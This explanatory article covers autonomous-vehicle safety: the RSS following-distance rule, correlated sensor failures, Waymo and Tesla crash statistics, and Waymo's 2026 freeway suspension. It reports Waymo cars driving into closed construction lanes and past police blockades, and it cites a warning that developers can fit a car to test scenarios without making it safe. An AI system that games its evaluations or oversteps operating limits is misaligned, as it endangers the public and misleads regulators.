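A cautious engineer could assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, but a car that left a 135-metre gap on a busy freeway would obstruct traffic, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values for such assumptions, because choosing them means deciding which mistakes by other drivers a car has to allow for.

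The proof covers a whole journey by repeating one step. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ and brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that this prevents a collision, as long as the front car keeps to its limit and doesn't reverse. The next dangerous moment also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies.

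*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that RSS used the mathematics of motion and hadn't stated its rules in formal logic, so nobody could work out their logical consequences, and it supplied such a logic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. Its method carries the proof over from the model to working code, and its software monitors whether a simulated car still behaves as the model assumes.

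RSS doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it could serve as a gatekeeper for a trained network. But the check needs the distance and speed of the car in front, and a pure end-to-end network outputs only steering and speed for its own car. Engineers would have to add a component to measure those two quantities.

### What the rule can't cover

If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the planner has no distance to put into the formula, and the car can drive into the lorry without the planner breaking any rule. The proof also fails if the front car slows down faster than the assumed limit. For example, a car that hits a concrete barrier stops far more abruptly than one that brakes at 8 m/s², and a car 79 metres behind it may not stop in time.

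Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use independent sensing systems to deal with missed objects. Suppose the cameras dangerously miss something about once in 32,000 hours, and so do the radar and lidar. If their errors are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Testing each system then takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving, far less than a billion. Engineers can also reuse the recordings after changing the software, because the way the car drives affects what its sensors pick up much less than it affects how other drivers react.

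But if radar and lidar also miss just 1% of what the cameras miss, the two systems fail together about once in three million hours, roughly 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Heavy rain, for example, could affect all three sensors at once.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, or 0.67 per million miles. Average human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance, or 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it was 95% lower.

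The human rate comes from police records and estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because denser areas have more crashes. It also raises the human rate because, by one official estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The analysis includes every crash regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to people outside the car.

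The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while average drivers would have been in 404. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with the 169 that average drivers would have had. In some of those 88, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, which no rule about Waymo's own following distance could prevent.

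An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also found a large benefit. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's own figures and the IIHS results by city, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), together show how much the choice of comparison matters.

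| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, in Waymo's analysis | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction in crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |

The two studies' results are similar for Phoenix and Los Angeles but very different for San Francisco. The studies cover different amounts of driving and may not count the same crashes. Waymo's human benchmark is also more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the rate for its own cars is only slightly higher. Much of Waymo's 90% figure therefore depends on whether that benchmark is right.

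Waymo's record also combines years of driving by different versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gives this as a reason for caution in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Remote staff can help the cars in unusual situations, so the record doesn't reflect the software alone. The 271 million miles are also too few to judge deaths separately, since at the national rate average drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

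### Tesla's figures

The public evidence on end-to-end systems comes mostly from Tesla and is much harder to interpret. Tesla says that FSD has about one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). But that figure is for FSD supervised by a driver, who may prevent many of the crashes it would otherwise cause.

Motorhead, a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, argues that crashes have increased faster than mileage. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which an airbag deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use rose by 186% to 414 off the highway, and by 160% to 536 on it. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36% to 42%. If off-highway miles were three times as dangerous as highway miles, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%. Most of the increase must therefore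 come from more driving, worse driving or differences in reporting.

Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that outsiders have trouble checking the federal crash records because parts are blacked out. The filings they describe also don't establish whether the software caused the deaths, since it could have been engaged without being at fault.

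Tesla's driverless taxis would be a fairer comparison, but they have driven much less. In July 2026 the company reported more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla started its service, an average driver would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla's result is therefore compatible with its cars being much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous.

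Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes in the two months after its service began, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service at about 8 km/h or less. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. A crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven, and a rate that combined test drives with taxi rides would be hard to interpret.

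### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in late 2025. In April and May 2026, several of its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into lanes under construction. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled the software in June and resumed the rides in July after an update, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove onto a stretch of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco while workers cleared debris. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Waymo says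 the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it doesn't contradict the regulators. Even a crash count that included freeways would not have shown the problem, because a car that drives through a work site without hitting anyone isn't counted. Three cars also made the same mistake on the same day. Because the cars run the same software, they are more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes.

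A rule against entering closed lanes is easy to write, but it is hard to recognise a closure from whatever cones, signs and lorries mark it. Federal regulators had found that the software didn't recognise freeway construction zones, and Waymo's second system evidently didn't prevent the entries either. If both systems fail to recognise a closure, both can classify a path through it as safe.

California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To do that, Waymo needs evidence about particular situations, which an average can't provide. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that developers can fit a car to the scenarios in a test without making it safe in similar ones. The problem returned after July's update, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

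### How far the lessons carry

Self-driving cars provide good evidence that a system containing large trained networks can have a much better safety record than human drivers. They provide much weaker evidence about whether Waymo's readable outputs and second system are the reason, because Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, chooses where its cars operate, and started years before Tesla's driverless service. Isolating the effect of the design would require running both designs with the same sensors on the same streets and counting the same kinds of crash.

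Driving is also unusually easy to specify. Nearly everyone agrees that a collision is bad, police and insurers already record collisions, and the physics of braking is well established. A car's output is little more than steering and speed, so a checker can examine every command. Coding agents and chatbots are harder to check, because a coding agent can write any program and a chatbot can give advice that affects someone else's decisions months later.

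Most other jobs also lack a human benchmark as good as the one for driving, which is based on billions of miles of ordinary traffic. A company that wants to know whether its invoice assistant is safer than its clerks would first have to find out how often the clerks pay the wrong supplier, and many of those mistakes may never have been noticed.
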